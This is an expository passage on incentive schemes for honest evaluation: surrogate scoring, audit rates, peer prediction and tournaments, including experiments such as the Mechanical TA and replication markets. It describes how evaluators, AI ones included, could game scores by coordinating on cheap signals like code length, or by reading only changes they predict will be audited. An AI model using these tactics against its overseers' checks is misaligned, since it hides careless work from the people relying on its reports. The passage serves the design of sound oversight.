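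The principal can instead have some changes audited twice. If the second audit is thorough enough to count as the truth, this amounts to the same method, with the advantage that the faults are natural ones. If both audits are ordinary ones with the same error rates and independent errors, the principal learns two numbers: how often one auditor flags a change, and how often both do. In the running example these are 17% and 7.3%. If the two verdicts were unrelated, both auditors would flag a change only 0.17², or 2.89%, of the time. The excess is related to informativeness by

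0.073 − 0.17² = b(1 − b)d²,

where b is the base rate, the share of changes that are faulty. If the principal knows that b is 0.1, he gets d = 0.7, and from the 17% he then gets e0 = 0.1 and e1 = 0.2. But if he wrongly believes that b is 0.2, the same data give him a d of 0.525 and an e1 of 0.41. Two audits give him two equations for three unknowns.

A third report on each change supplies the missing equation. Liu and colleagues use this to do without an auditor. They score each forecaster against a randomly chosen peer, whose probability they convert to a 0 or 1 by a random draw, so that a report of 0.7 becomes a 1 with probability 0.7. They then estimate the error rates of this reference signal from how often one peer's report on an item becomes a 1 (r1), how often two peers' reports both do (r2), and how often three peers' reports all do (r3).

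Suppose three evaluators have the error rates of the running example and err independently. Then r1 = 0.17, r2 = 0.073 and r3 = 0.0521. Let u be the chance that an evaluator flags a faulty change and v the chance that it flags a sound one. The three equations give

u + v = (r3 − r1r2)/(r2 − r1²) = 0.9

uv = (r1r3 − r2²)/(r2 − r1²) = 0.08.

The two numbers that add up to 0.9 and multiply to 0.08 are 0.8 and 0.1, so one group of changes gets flagged 80% of the time and the other 10%. Since the overall rate is 17%, the first group makes up a tenth of the batch. This calculation doesn't require knowing the truth about any change. Liu and colleagues prove that agreement among four or more evaluators would add nothing to these equations.

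### The one bit that the reports cannot supply

We can't tell from the equations which group is faulty. It could be that 10% of changes are faulty, and the evaluators flag 80% of the faulty changes and 10% of the sound ones. The same agreement rates, among any number of evaluators, would result if 90% of changes were faulty and the evaluators flagged 10% of the faulty changes and 80% of the sound ones. In that second case, e1 is 0.9, e0 is 0.8, and the evaluators are mostly wrong. Even unlimited data of this kind can't distinguish the two cases, because the agreement rates are identical.

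Competent evaluators could create the second pattern by agreeing to report the opposite of what they find. The principal needs to learn from another source whether more or less than half of the changes are faulty. If he knows that most changes are sound, he can rule out the second world. If he gets this wrong, he puts error rates of 0.9 and 0.8 into the formula, and an honest evaluator's best report becomes 1 − q, so an evaluator that is 90% sure of a fault does best to report 0.1.

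The bit doesn't help if exactly half of the changes are faulty, because both worlds then have the same base rate. An earlier version of the work, *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018), suggests adding items with known answers to make one group larger. A principal who is sure that the auditor flags faulty changes more often than sound ones can rule out the second world another way, because d must then be positive.

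If the scheme has the bit and enough items and forecasters, each forecaster does best by reporting honestly whatever the others do, provided that everyone uses the same reporting strategy on all items. Liu and Chen prove that a scheme without access to the truth needs this restriction. If all the peers always say "sound", their estimated d is zero and the scheme gives no reward, so forecasters no longer gain by agreeing on an uninformative answer.

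### Tests on human forecasts

Liu and Chen compared estimated error rates with true ones in seven existing datasets, in which groups of people answered yes-or-no questions about US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The table shows the results, with d calculated from the error rates.

| Questions | True e1, e0 | Estimated e1, e0 | True d | Estimated d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
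| State capitals, group a | 0.53, 0.23 | 0.51, 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| State capitals, group b | 0.45, 0.22 | 0.45, 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| State capitals, group c | 0.49, 0.15 | 0.47, 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| General knowledge | 0.49, 0.45 | 0.35, 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Skin lesions | 0.29, 0.43 | 0.13, 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Art prices, group a | 0.26, 0.67 | 0.23, 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Art prices, group b | 0.13, 0.61 | 0.13, 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

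The estimates of the separate rates are close to the true values for state capitals and art prices. The method even detected that people were wrong more often than right about one of the two classes of artwork. But d is too high in six of the seven datasets and never too low. This is probably because people share misconceptions, so they agree more often than they would if their errors were independent. The extra agreement then raises the accuracy calculated from the equations.

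If the formula used those estimated rates for general knowledge, the best report would range only from 0.41, for someone certain that the answer is no, to 0.59, for someone certain that it is yes.

The 2023 paper tests the complete scoring method on 14 datasets: the seven above, four years of geopolitical forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, and three rounds of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Liu and colleagues calculated each participant's surrogate score from other people's forecasts alone and compared it with their score against the real outcomes. They used three scoring rules, all set up so that lower scores are better.

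The two kinds of score were roughly linearly related, with slopes of 0.74 for the quadratic rule, 0.73 for the logarithmic rule and 0.84 for a rule based on ranks. An unbiased method would have a slope of 1. The surrogate scores made forecasters look about 20% better than they were. Liu and colleagues suggest multiplying the surrogate scores by a constant such as 1.25, which would not change the incentives. A principal would need some real outcomes to find the right constant for their own data.

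The correlation matters more than the slope for comparing forecasters. It was above 0.8 in nine of the 14 datasets under all three rules, and four rival methods reached that level in fewer datasets. Identifying the best forecasters was harder. Of those in the top 10% by surrogate score, 40% were also in the top 10% by the quadratic score against the outcomes, four times the rate expected by chance.

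The seven geopolitical datasets suited the method well. The majority was right on 86% to 96% of their questions, compared with 58% to 76% in the other seven, and most had hundreds of forecasts per question. When Liu and colleagues cut the data to four or five forecasts per question, the correlations fell. The method still kept a correlation above 0.5 in at least half of the datasets, which none of the competing methods did. But the simpler proxy rule of Witkowski and colleagues, which needs no error rates, reached correlations above 0.8 in more datasets under the quadratic and logarithmic scoring rules. With few reports per item, correcting with estimated error rates can add more error than it removes.

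These comparisons test surrogate scores only as a measure, since the scores did not affect what the forecasters earned. A programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, did use them to award prizes. It aimed to estimate how likely the findings of 3,000 social science papers were to hold up if other researchers repeated the work. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) reports that the programme planned only about 250 replications, whose results would take a year or more to arrive. The team therefore ranked survey participants by surrogate score each month and paid the best ones immediately, and participation rose afterwards.

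*Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) describes the first round, in which 226 people predicted replication rates overall, by field and by period. The 24 highest-ranked participants shared $960. The proof of honesty doesn't cover these prizes, because they depend on rank and are not proportional to the score, so someone in the middle of the ranking can gain by gambling on extreme reports.

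Gordon and colleagues also combined the survey answers using surrogate scores and compared the result with prices in a separate prediction market. Across the 12 questions the correlation was 0.935, but the plain average of the answers did just as well, at 0.957. Correlation also doesn't show whether estimates are too high or too low overall. For the overall replication rate, the plain average and the combination based on ranks were both 49%, while the combination based on the quadratic rule was 31%. In 2026, the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* reported that 49% of 164 papers had replicated. Twelve questions are very few for estimating error rates, so this is weak evidence against the method, but it doesn't support the quadratic version.

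*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares the project's later forecasts for individual papers with 37 replications and finds that 73% were right. The project used markets as well as surveys, so this figure doesn't show what the surrogate scores contributed.

### Errors that the evaluator must not foresee

The whole correction depends on conditional independence: the auditor's error rates must not vary with anything the evaluator can see. If they do, the chance of a flag is no longer 0.1 + 0.7q, and the evaluator's best report is no longer its belief. (A later section works through such a case.)

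A principal who notices that his auditor is worse at cryptographic code can use separate error rates for that code. Each group of changes then needs its own known answers. If he divides 50 known faults among ten groups, the standard error of each group's e1 is about 0.18, nearly as large as the rate itself. He can also separate only the groups he can recognise, while the evaluator may detect patterns in the auditor's mistakes that the principal has never thought of.

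If the error rates come from agreement among evaluators, the evaluators' errors must be independent too. Liu, Wang and Chen state that if participants can coordinate on side information, no mechanism can elicit honest forecasts without access to the truth. Suppose three evaluators know nothing about faults but flag 80% of long changes and 10% of short ones, and one change in ten is long. Their agreement rates are again 0.17, 0.073 and 0.0521, so the equations again give an e1 of 0.2 and an e0 of 0.1, but these are the error rates for detecting long changes rather than faults. If length is unrelated to faults, testing the evaluators on changes with known answers would reveal the mistake, because they would flag faulty and sound changes equally often.

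## How many reports must be audited

Whether 300 audits are enough depends on what the principal wants from them. If he wants the evaluator to read the code even though only 3% of its reports get checked, the answer depends on the audit rate and on how much is at stake in each audit. If he wants to tell which of two evaluators is better, it depends on the number of audits and the auditor's accuracy, and raising the stakes doesn't help.

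### The least audit rate

In the mechanism of Gao and colleagues, the principal scores the audited reports and pays a constant W for each of the others. Let c be the cost to the evaluator of examining one change carefully. Let H be its average score on an audited report if it does so, and L the best average it can get without examining anything. Careful work is worthwhile if

pH + (1 − p)W − c ≥ pL + (1 − p)W.

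The constant W appears on both sides and cancels, so it can be anything, including zero. Writing G for the reward gap H − L, the least audit rate is

p = c/G.

If careful work earns 20c more than careless work on an audited report, the principal has to audit 5% of the reports. At any higher rate, careful honesty is a dominant strategy. If careful work earns less than c more, even auditing every report won't make the effort worthwhile.

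The same ratio appears in the economics of crime. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1968 paper by Becker, which assumed that offenders weigh the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), an agent stops gaming a classifier exactly when its gain from gaming is no more than the audit rate times the penalty.

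L is the score of the best effortless strategy, which may be better than guessing. Gao and colleagues assume that an evaluator can see superficial signals, such as an essay's length or its grammatical errors, without effort. The better these signals predict the auditor's verdict, the smaller G becomes and the more audits the principal needs. If they predict it as well as careful reading does, no audit rate will make an evaluator read carefully, and the principal has no reason to want it to.

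The formula assumes that the evaluator's behaviour responds to its score, so the score has to feed into something that changes what the evaluator does, such as its training. Describing a reward in a prompt may not be enough. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran 240 trials with two language models on 60 tasks with checkable answers and found no detectable effect of telling the models about incentives. Changing the computing resources the models could use did raise success on the hardest kind of task, from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost.

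### A noisy auditor needs a higher rate

To see how the auditor's errors affect G, we need a specific score. Gao and colleagues use one that rewards agreement beyond chance. Suppose the evaluator either flags or passes each change. It gains a point if its report on an audited change matches the auditor's verdict, and loses a point if its report on another, randomly chosen change matches the auditor's verdict on a third, unrelated one. An evaluator that passes everything gains and loses points equally often, so its average score is zero.

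Let r be the evaluator's report and z the auditor's verdict, with 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass. The average score is then

Pr(the two match on the same change) − Pr(they match on unrelated changes) = 2 Cov(r, z).

Cov(r, z), the covariance, is the average of r × z minus the product of the two averages, and it is zero if the report and the verdict are unrelated. Under conditional independence, the auditor's average verdict on a change is e0 + d × y, whatever the evaluator reported. The constant e0 adds nothing to a covariance, so

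Cov(r, z) = d × Cov(r, y).

The score for careful work therefore shrinks by the factor d, while the score for uninformed reports stays at zero. If G₁ is the gap with a perfect auditor, the least rate becomes

p = c/(d × G₁).

If a perfect auditor would have to check 10% of the reports, the auditor in the running example, with d = 0.7, has to check 14.3%. With this auditor, an audit rate of 3% is enough only if G₁ is at least c/(0.03 × 0.7), or about 48c.

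Other scores lose a different amount. With the uncorrected quadratic rule, the gain from careful reading shrinks by d². The corrected rule keeps the whole gain but produces a wider range of scores. If the principal has to rescale that range to a width of 1, only about 64% of the gain remains. So when rewards are capped, the principal still needs extra audits if the auditor is noisy.

### Larger stakes instead of more audits

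Since p = c/G, a principal who doubles every reward can halve the audit rate. Gao and colleagues assume a fixed scoring function and look for the lowest rate that works with it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, call this assumption extremely restrictive, because the principal can make the necessary rate arbitrarily small by scaling up the rewards. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* describes the limiting case, a "huge penalty" mechanism for perfect verification. If grades run from 0 to 1 and the principal checks one agent in a thousand, a penalty of 2,000 is enough to deter a false report.

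Most evaluators can't pay such penalties, a restriction economists call limited liability. In its strictest form, no payment may be negative. Suppose examining one change costs c, and an evaluator that reads carefully is as accurate as the auditor, finding 80% of the faults and flagging 10% of the sound changes. Its average agreement-minus-chance score is 0.088. The principal can avoid negative payments by adding 1 to each score, which then lies between 0 and 2, and multiplying the result by a constant K. At an audit rate of 3%, K has to be at least c/(0.03 × 0.088), or about 378c, which makes the largest payment for a single report about 756c.

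On average the evaluator receives 12.3c per report, over twelve times the cost of its work, whatever the audit rate. At a rate of 0.3% the payments are ten times as large, but the evaluator receives them a tenth as often. A risk-neutral evaluator would accept either, so the principal could skip nine-tenths of the audits without paying more.

In practice rewards have an upper limit. A student can't earn more than full marks, and a principal won't pay more for a task than the task is worth. In Su's model, the smallest bonus that makes effort worthwhile is

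bonus = c/(s × Δ),

where s is the chance that the principal checks the result and Δ is the amount by which effort raises the probability of success. With s = 0.03 and Δ = 0.5, the bonus is 67c. If it can't exceed the value of the task, the principal can't motivate effort on any task worth less than that, and the threshold grows without limit as s approaches zero.

Risk is another obstacle. With 300 audits, reading the whole batch carefully raises the evaluator's expected pay by 10,000c, which just covers the cost of reading. The standard deviation of total pay is about 3,900c. With 30 audits and payments ten times as large, it is about 12,000c, which is more than careful reading adds to expected pay. A risk-averse owner of an evaluator would want extra pay to accept this.

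Larger penalties can also weaken the auditor's own incentive to check. Agarwal and colleagues model an auditor that earns a reward for each catch, bears a cost for each check, and pays for false alarms. If it can choose when to check, neither side settles on a fixed action. In the mixed equilibrium, where both act at random with fixed probabilities, the share of good answers is

(reward for a catch − cost of a check)/(reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm).

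If these are 10, 1 and 2, the share is 75%. The penalty for bad answers doesn't appear in this formula. Doubling the difference between the rewards for good and bad answers halves the rate of checking but leaves the share of good answers at 75%. Because this equilibrium is generally unstable in training, Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards as the two models learn. This reduced what they call hallucinations in programming tasks by up to 52% with a model of about 7 billion parameters. A principal who draws 300 changes at random avoids the problem, as long as he pays for the audits no matter how few faults they find.

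### Paying by rank

A tournament also keeps payments non-negative, because the principal ranks the evaluators by score and pays prizes fixed in advance. Xu and colleagues work through a case with two agents. Each chooses an effort e at a cost of e², and its score follows a normal distribution with mean e and variance 1 + σ². The 1 comes from luck in the quality of the agent's work, and the σ² comes from the principal checking only some of that work. The agent with the higher score takes the whole prize.

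If both agents make the same effort ξ, each wins half the time. A little extra effort raises an agent's chance of winning at a rate of

1/(2√(π(1 + σ²))).

The agents have no reason to change their effort if this rate times the prize equals 2ξ, the marginal cost of effort. The necessary prize is therefore

4ξ√(π(1 + σ²)).

The prize must also be at least 2ξ², the cost of both agents' work, or the agents would do better not to take part. For ξ = 1, the prize is 7.1 if σ² = 0 and 14.2 if σ² = 3. Doubling the number of audits roughly halves σ², so going from σ² = 3 to 1.5 lowers the prize to 11.2. More audits can't lower it below 7.1, because they don't reduce the luck in the agents' own work.

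In Xu and colleagues' simulations with 50 agents, the total payment needed to sustain a given effort also fell as the share of checked tasks rose, until the payment equaled the cost of the effort. But making that effort is only an equilibrium, no longer a dominant strategy. The model also assumes that agents report truthfully, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a winner-take-all prize may tempt agents to make their scores more variable, since an agent that is behind has nothing to lose. They mention a proposal to restore truthfulness by adding noise to the scores, but the noise may weaken the incentive to work.

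### Telling a good evaluator from a poor one

Raising the stakes doesn't help the principal measure an evaluator, because multiplying every score by 1,000 also multiplies the noise by 1,000. He needs more audits or better ones. For this purpose, the number of audits matters, not the fraction of reports audited. A random sample of 300 changes measures an evaluator that reads a million changes almost as accurately as one that reads 10,000, although the incentive per report would be a hundred times weaker for the evaluator with the larger workload.

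Suppose evaluator A finds 80% of the faults and evaluator B finds 60%, and both flag 10% of the sound changes. The audit sample contains about 30 faulty changes, of which A finds about 24 and B about 18. The difference between them is about six changes, and the auditor gets some of those wrong.

If the average difference between two scores is g and its variance per audited change is V, the number of audits needed is about

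n = 7.85 × V/g².

The factor 7.85 gives the principal an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of seeing one where there is none. If the evaluators and the running example's auditor err independently, A's agreement-minus-chance score exceeds B's by 0.025 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.40 per change. The principal would then need about 2,000 audits. With 300, the standard error is 0.023, almost as large as the average difference, and he would detect the difference only about one time in five.

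The number of audits also depends on the auditor, because the difference g shrinks by the factor d and the sample size depends inversely on g squared. If V stayed the same, the number of audits would grow exactly as 1/d². The corrected score gives the same result, because its g stays the same while its variance grows by 1/d². The table gives approximate numbers of audits when one change in ten is faulty. The guessing evaluator flags 17% of changes at random, as many as A does.

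| Comparison | Perfect auditor | d = 0.7 | d = 0.1 (both error rates 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against an evaluator that guesses | 40 | 100 | 7,000 |
| A against B | 900 | 2,000 | 124,000 |

The number of audits needed grows a little faster than 1/d² as d falls, because a noisy auditor also flags many sound changes, which increases V when faults are rare. With d = 0.7, 300 audits are plenty to detect an evaluator that guesses, but far too few to rank two competent ones. With d = 0.1, ranking two competent evaluators would require auditing twelve times as many changes as the batch contains.

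### Auditing some reports more than others

So far every report has had the same chance of an audit. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) lets the chance depend on the report's content. In its model, a student gives an essay a high or a low grade and earns a reward R only if a teaching assistant checks the grade and agrees with it.

With a fixed audit rate, this simple reward fails in the running example. An evaluator that passes every change agrees with the auditor 83% of the time, while one that works as carefully as the auditor agrees only 80.6% of the time. No fixed rate makes the careful work worthwhile. The solution is to audit the rarer report more often, so that a correct flag has a better chance of earning the reward. Zarkoob and colleagues prove that the smallest sufficient rates are

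audit rate for a pass = (c/R)/(Pr(flag | flag) − Pr(flag))

audit rate for a flag = (c/R)/(Pr(pass | pass) − Pr(pass)).

Here Pr(flag | flag) is the chance that one of the two will flag a change, given that the other has flagged it. In the running example it is 0.43, compared with 0.17 for a random change. For passes, the figures are 0.883 and 0.83. Passes therefore need an audit rate of 3.9c/R, and flags need 18.8c/R. If R is 213c, the principal audits 1.8% of the 8,300 passes and 8.8% of the 1,700 flags, or 150 of each. An evaluator then earns 3.2c per report after costs whether it passes everything, flags everything or reads every change. If R is slightly larger, reading every change earns the most.

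The largest payment is now 213c, compared with 756c for the agreement-minus-chance score with the same 300 audits. When averaging the audit results, the principal must give each audited pass more weight than each audited flag to correct for the uneven sampling.

In Zarkoob and colleagues' example, 80% of essays are good, every grader is right 90% of the time, and R is 25c. With three students per essay, the teaching assistant must read half of the essays if the checking rate is fixed, but only 18% if it depends on the student's report. With ten students per essay, the 18% rises to 23% because more reports could trigger a check. The best rates depend only on a student's own report, so honesty remains a dominant strategy. The assistant must sometimes read an essay but leave some of its graders unchecked. Checking all the graders of every essay read would upset the balance between the two rates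 and increase the total work.

These rates are for an evaluator that only cares about its pay. If an agent also prefers a particular answer, the principal has to audit that answer more. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* studies students who report their own scores on a home exam and want high grades. Under perfect verification, the best policy gives everyone at least a minimum grade γ, never checks reports below it, and checks a higher report t with probability

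(t − γ)/(t + ξ),

where −ξ is the lowest grade a cheat can get. With γ = 0.6, a report of 0.9 has a 33% chance of a check if cheats get zero, and a 16% chance if they get −1. Using the distribution of American SAT scores, checking about 20% of students is enough to keep the average overgrading below 5% of the grade, even if no grade can be negative. If verification is noisy and grades can't be negative, the paper conjectures, nothing does better than a mixture of checking everyone and giving everyone full marks.

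Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, consider false claims for benefits or credit. They assume that whenever several equilibria exist, the agents choose the one that is worst for the principal. If the principal wants to limit the expected gain from any false claim to u, he must audit a claim with probability

(payment − u)/penalty.

For example, if the penalty is 300 and u is 50, he audits 17% of claims for 100 and 50% of claims for 200. Das and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, he does no better by waiting to see how many claims of each size come in than by fixing the probabilities in advance. They assume, among other things, that there are so many agents that no single claim affects the overall pattern, and that an audit always detects a false claim.

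The best audit rate also depends on whether the principal only wants to deter cheating or also benefits from rejecting the cheats he catches. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* shows that this benefit can make the best rate either higher or lower, depending on how many agents a slightly higher rate would deter.

### Keeping the audits unpredictable

In all these schemes the evaluator may know the probability of an audit, but it must not know which reports the lottery will pick. If it could tell that 9,000 of the 10,000 changes would never be audited, it would read only the other 1,000 and report the base rate for the rest. It would get the same scores as if it had read everything, with a tenth of the reading. The principal's measurements would also be wrong, because the audited reports would look excellent but would not be representative of the others.

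Partial knowledge of which changes will be audited is harmful too. Suppose the minimum audit rate, c/G, is 3%, and the principal audits 3% of changes on average. If the evaluator notices that short changes have a 5% chance of an audit and long ones a 1% chance, it reads only the short ones. The chance of an audit has to be at least c/G for every change, given everything the evaluator can see before it decides whether to read.

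The simplest protection is to collect all the reports before drawing the sample, as in the running example. The evaluator then can't tell beforehand which changes will be audited, unless the draw favours certain kinds of change. A principal who can't wait can mix changes with known answers into the ordinary work. *Mechanical TA 2* (Zarkoob, Abdolhosseini and Leyton-Brown, 2021) describes a grading system that does this with essays from earlier years. It deducts the square of each grading error from a score of ten, so one error of two points loses twice as many points as two errors of one point. Using old essays saves auditing time, because many students can grade the same one. But the audit works only if students can't recognise the old essays, and an AI evaluator may have seen published examples in training.

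### Three years of spot checks in a classroom

The University of British Columbia has used the constant-payment mechanism since 2011. In *Mechanical TA*, Wright, Thornton and Leyton-Brown (2015) report on its first three years in a course on computers and society with about 70 students. Each student wrote 14 short essays, too many in total for teaching assistants to mark, and classmates graded the 11 that were weekly assignments.

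Every student began under supervision, with an assistant marking each of their reviews. Those who reviewed well enough became independent and automatically received 100% for each review unless an assistant checked it. Assistants checked a random selection of essays, as well as every essay whose mark was above a threshold (80% in 2013), because giving everyone a high mark is the easiest way to avoid work. An assistant who found a poor review could also go back and mark the student's earlier ones. A single check could therefore lower a careless student's marks for weeks of reviews, which strengthened the deterrent without increasing the penalty for any one review.

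In 2011 the standard for independence was low, and the assistants later had to return many students to supervision. In 2013 the course added practice essays that several assistants had already marked, and a more detailed grading guide. Nearly a third of the class became independent after one assignment, and everyone did by the end. Only one student had to return to supervision. That year, independent students wrote clearly better reviews than supervised ones, and exam marks were higher than in either earlier year.

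These results show that the system was workable and that it identified the better reviewers. They don't show how much the audits contributed, because no comparison group did the same reviews without spot checks, and the practice essays and the new guide were introduced together. Wright and colleagues also didn't measure the cost of effort or the reward gap, so the course doesn't test the formula p = c/G.

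The 2021 version lets the instructor choose the number of spot checks and draws them at random by default, though it can also target high grades. It can reward students for agreeing with one another on unchecked essays, but this option is off by default because Gao and colleagues found that such rewards increase the number of audits needed. Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown (2024), in *Mechanical TA 2*, added algorithms that estimate how well each student grades and use those estimates to direct the assistants' checks. They evaluated the system with data from four offerings of a large undergraduate class.

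## Whether comparing evaluators with each other saves audits

If the principal audits 300 of the 10,000 code changes, the reports on the other 9,700 earn a constant amount whatever they contain. The principal could instead run a second evaluator on the same changes and reward the two for agreeing on the unaudited ones. Gao and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, combining this comparison with audits requires at least as many audits as auditing alone and gives a weaker guarantee, even though the second set of reports is extra information. Xu and colleagues reply in *Spot Check Equivalence* that those assumptions are too narrow.

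### Coordinating on a cheap signal

Most work on peer prediction assumes that an evaluator receives one signal about each item. Gao and colleagues allow for two, a high-quality signal that takes careful examination and a superficial signal, such as length. In their 2016 model, the superficial signal is unrelated to quality and is the same for everyone who glances at the item.

Suppose two evaluators are each as accurate as the auditor in the running example, and their errors are independent. If both read the changes carefully, they average 0.088 on the agreement-minus-chance score from the last section. If both instead flag the longest 17% of changes without reading them, they flag as many as before but agree on every one, so they average 2 × 0.17 × 0.83 = 0.282, about three times as high. Subtracting chance agreement doesn't prevent this, because length varies from one change to the next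 just as quality does.

Gao and colleagues consider every scheme that scores reports only against other reports and that the principal can run, for any group of three or more evaluators, without knowing how the signals are distributed. This excludes the original method of Miller and colleagues, which requires that knowledge. They ask whether such a scheme can make honesty Pareto dominant, meaning that when everyone is honest, every evaluator is rewarded at least as well as in any other equilibrium, and at least one is rewarded better.

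Their first theorem is that no such scheme can make honesty pay best in every setting. Take two signals that evaluators could report honestly in equilibrium, and suppose that reporting A pays more than reporting B. If A is quality and B is length, evaluators earn more by reporting quality. But in another setting, quality has B's distribution and length has A's, so they earn more by reporting length. The principal can't tell which setting he is in, because he sees only reports. And if no two signals differ in pay, reporting quality never pays more than reporting the easier signal.

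The second theorem proves a stronger result for the case where examination takes effort. For every such scheme, there is a setting in which all evaluators are strictly better off reporting the no-effort signal. The proof gives this signal exactly the same distribution as the high-quality one, so both earn the same reward, but only the high-quality signal takes effort.

### Why the mixture needs more audits

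An auditor's verdict depends on quality, not length, so audits let the principal separate the two. The third theorem compares two ways of using audits. In both, an audited report earns a score against the auditor's verdict. An unaudited report earns a constant amount in the simple scheme and a peer-prediction score in the mixture. Suppose that, without audits, reporting the low-effort signal is an equilibrium that earns evaluators at least as much as honesty, even when examining the work takes no effort. Then the mixture needs at least as high an audit rate to make honesty Pareto dominant as the simple scheme needs to make honesty a dominant strategy.

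In the proof, honesty can prevail in two ways. The audits may eliminate the low-effort equilibrium, so that an evaluator prefers to read even when its peers don't. The audits must then outweigh both the effort of reading, which is the same as in the simple scheme, and the lost reward for agreeing with peers. Alternatively, the low-effort equilibrium may survive while the audits make honesty more rewarding. The peer scores favour the low-effort signal, so the audits must make up for that difference as well as the effort of reading.

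The running example shows how large the difference can be. Let K be the value of one point of score, and let it be just large enough for the simple scheme to work with the actual audit rate of 3%, so that reading one change costs c = 0.03 × 0.088K. Honest evaluators earn 0.088K per report whether the comparison is with the auditor or with a peer, because all of them are equally accurate. If length is unrelated to faults, evaluators that go by length earn nothing on audited reports and 0.282K on the others. Honesty therefore pays better only if

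0.088K − c > (1 − p) × 0.282K,

which requires an audit rate p of about 70%. The principal would need 7,000 audits instead of 300. To make a single evaluator switch from length to reading while its peers stay with length, he would need 7,700.

He can lower these numbers by making the peer rewards small compared with the audit rewards. But the required rate falls to 3% only as the peer rewards fall to zero, which leaves him with the simple scheme.

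Gao and colleagues check peer-prediction mechanisms from twelve papers, and all of them meet the theorem's condition, including several designed to make honesty the highest-paying equilibrium. The check assumes that the low-effort signal takes each possible value equally often. Evaluators can always find such a signal, for instance by computing a hash (a scrambled number) from the item's description.

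A later version, *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2020), allows the low-effort signal to carry some information about quality, as long as careful examination provides more. A large class of students might not agree on one superficial feature, but the paper argues that they may not have to, because students who each combine several such features could still arrive at similar grades.

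Whether comparing evaluators with each other saves audits depends on what guarantee the principal wants. If he only needs honesty to be one equilibrium among several, he may need no audits. In the example, honest reading is an equilibrium under peer scores alone once K is more than about 11 times the cost of reading a change. The extra audits rule out the other equilibria, so the theorem matters only to a principal who thinks his evaluators might end up in one of them.

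### The reply

Xu and colleagues name three assumptions behind the result: the principal adds up payments item by item, his payment function is fixed, and careless evaluators all see the same signal. The first two, about payments, matter less than the third.

A tournament can sustain a given level of effort for less money than per-item payments, but it doesn't stop evaluators from coordinating. In the tournament that Xu and colleagues simulate, an evaluator earns a fixed amount for each rival it outscores and half that amount for each tie. Fifty equally good, honest evaluators each outscore half of their rivals on average. If all 50 judge items by length instead, they all tie, and each earns the same amount as before without reading the items. An evaluator that starts reading them disagrees with the rest and comes last.

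The complaint about fixed payments is fair when audits are the only source of reward, as the last section showed, but larger rewards help little when evaluators are also rewarded for agreeing with each other. If the principal multiplies all the rewards in the example until the effort of reading is negligible by comparison, he still has to audit 69% of the reports, because the reward for agreeing on length grows too.

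Xu and colleagues object that the theorem assumes peer prediction fails without audits, so its conclusion that peer prediction doesn't help is unsurprising. But Gao and colleagues derive this failure, mechanism by mechanism, from the existence of a shared signal that everyone can observe with little effort. Xu and colleagues accept that the critique is potentially very strong wherever such signals exist. For example, people who label language models' answers can judge how authoritative an answer sounds much more easily than whether it is true.

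### How many audits a peer is worth

Xu and colleagues compare peer prediction with spot checking by defining a scheme's spot check equivalence, which is the largest share of tasks that the principal could check at random against the truth without doing better than the scheme. A scheme with an equivalence of 0.4 is as good as checking 40% of tasks, and one with an equivalence of 0 is no better than paying at random. The comparison assumes a perfect auditor, so a scheme would look better when compared with a noisy auditor.

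Xu and colleagues want to compare schemes by the total payment each needs to sustain a given effort, but this takes a long time to compute, so they use two substitutes. Sensitivity is the amount by which a little more effort raises an agent's score, divided by the score's standard deviation. Measurement integrity, taken from *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2021), is the correlation between agents' scores and the true quality of their reports. Xu and colleagues prove that the two substitutes always rank schemes the same way if scores follow a normal distribution and there are very many agents. The principal can estimate sensitivity without knowing any true answers by replacing some of an agent's reports with random ones and measuring how far its score drops.

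In the main simulation, 50 agents work on 500 tasks. Five agents do each task, so each agent does 50. Every task has four possible answers, and the error rates come from a dataset in which online workers judged the sentiment of remarks about the weather. An agent that makes full effort is right 67% to 87% of the time, depending on the true answer. An agent that makes no effort guesses at random. At an effort of 0.6, a 60/40 mix of the two, an agent is right about 55% of the time.

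At that effort, two simple schemes, output agreement and the peer truth serum, did better than checking 60% of the tasks. Output agreement rewards matching answers, and the peer truth serum gives a larger reward for matching on a rare answer. Checking 60% would give each agent about 30 exact comparisons, which were less useful than noisy comparisons on all 50 tasks.

Mutual-information methods did slightly worse than checking 50%. They build on *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016), which rewards an agent for how much information its reports carry about a peer's. An agent can't increase this amount by distorting what it saw, and reports that never vary earn nothing. These methods improved when each agent had more tasks, because they have to estimate how two agents' answers are related. When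 agents made little effort, every peer scheme did badly because the peers' reports were mostly noise.

These are large savings, but the simulation has no low-effort signal that agents could report instead of evaluating carefully. Its careless agents guess independently, so they disagree with one another and their scores fall. In Gao and colleagues' model, careless agents agree perfectly. Both results can be right because they assume different kinds of carelessness.

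### What honest reporting hides

The simulated agents choose how hard to work but always report what they see, so the simulation can't show whether an agent would replace its observation with a report that scores higher. This limitation matters most for output agreement, which was among the best schemes in the simulation even though agents can get the maximum score by all giving the same answer every time.

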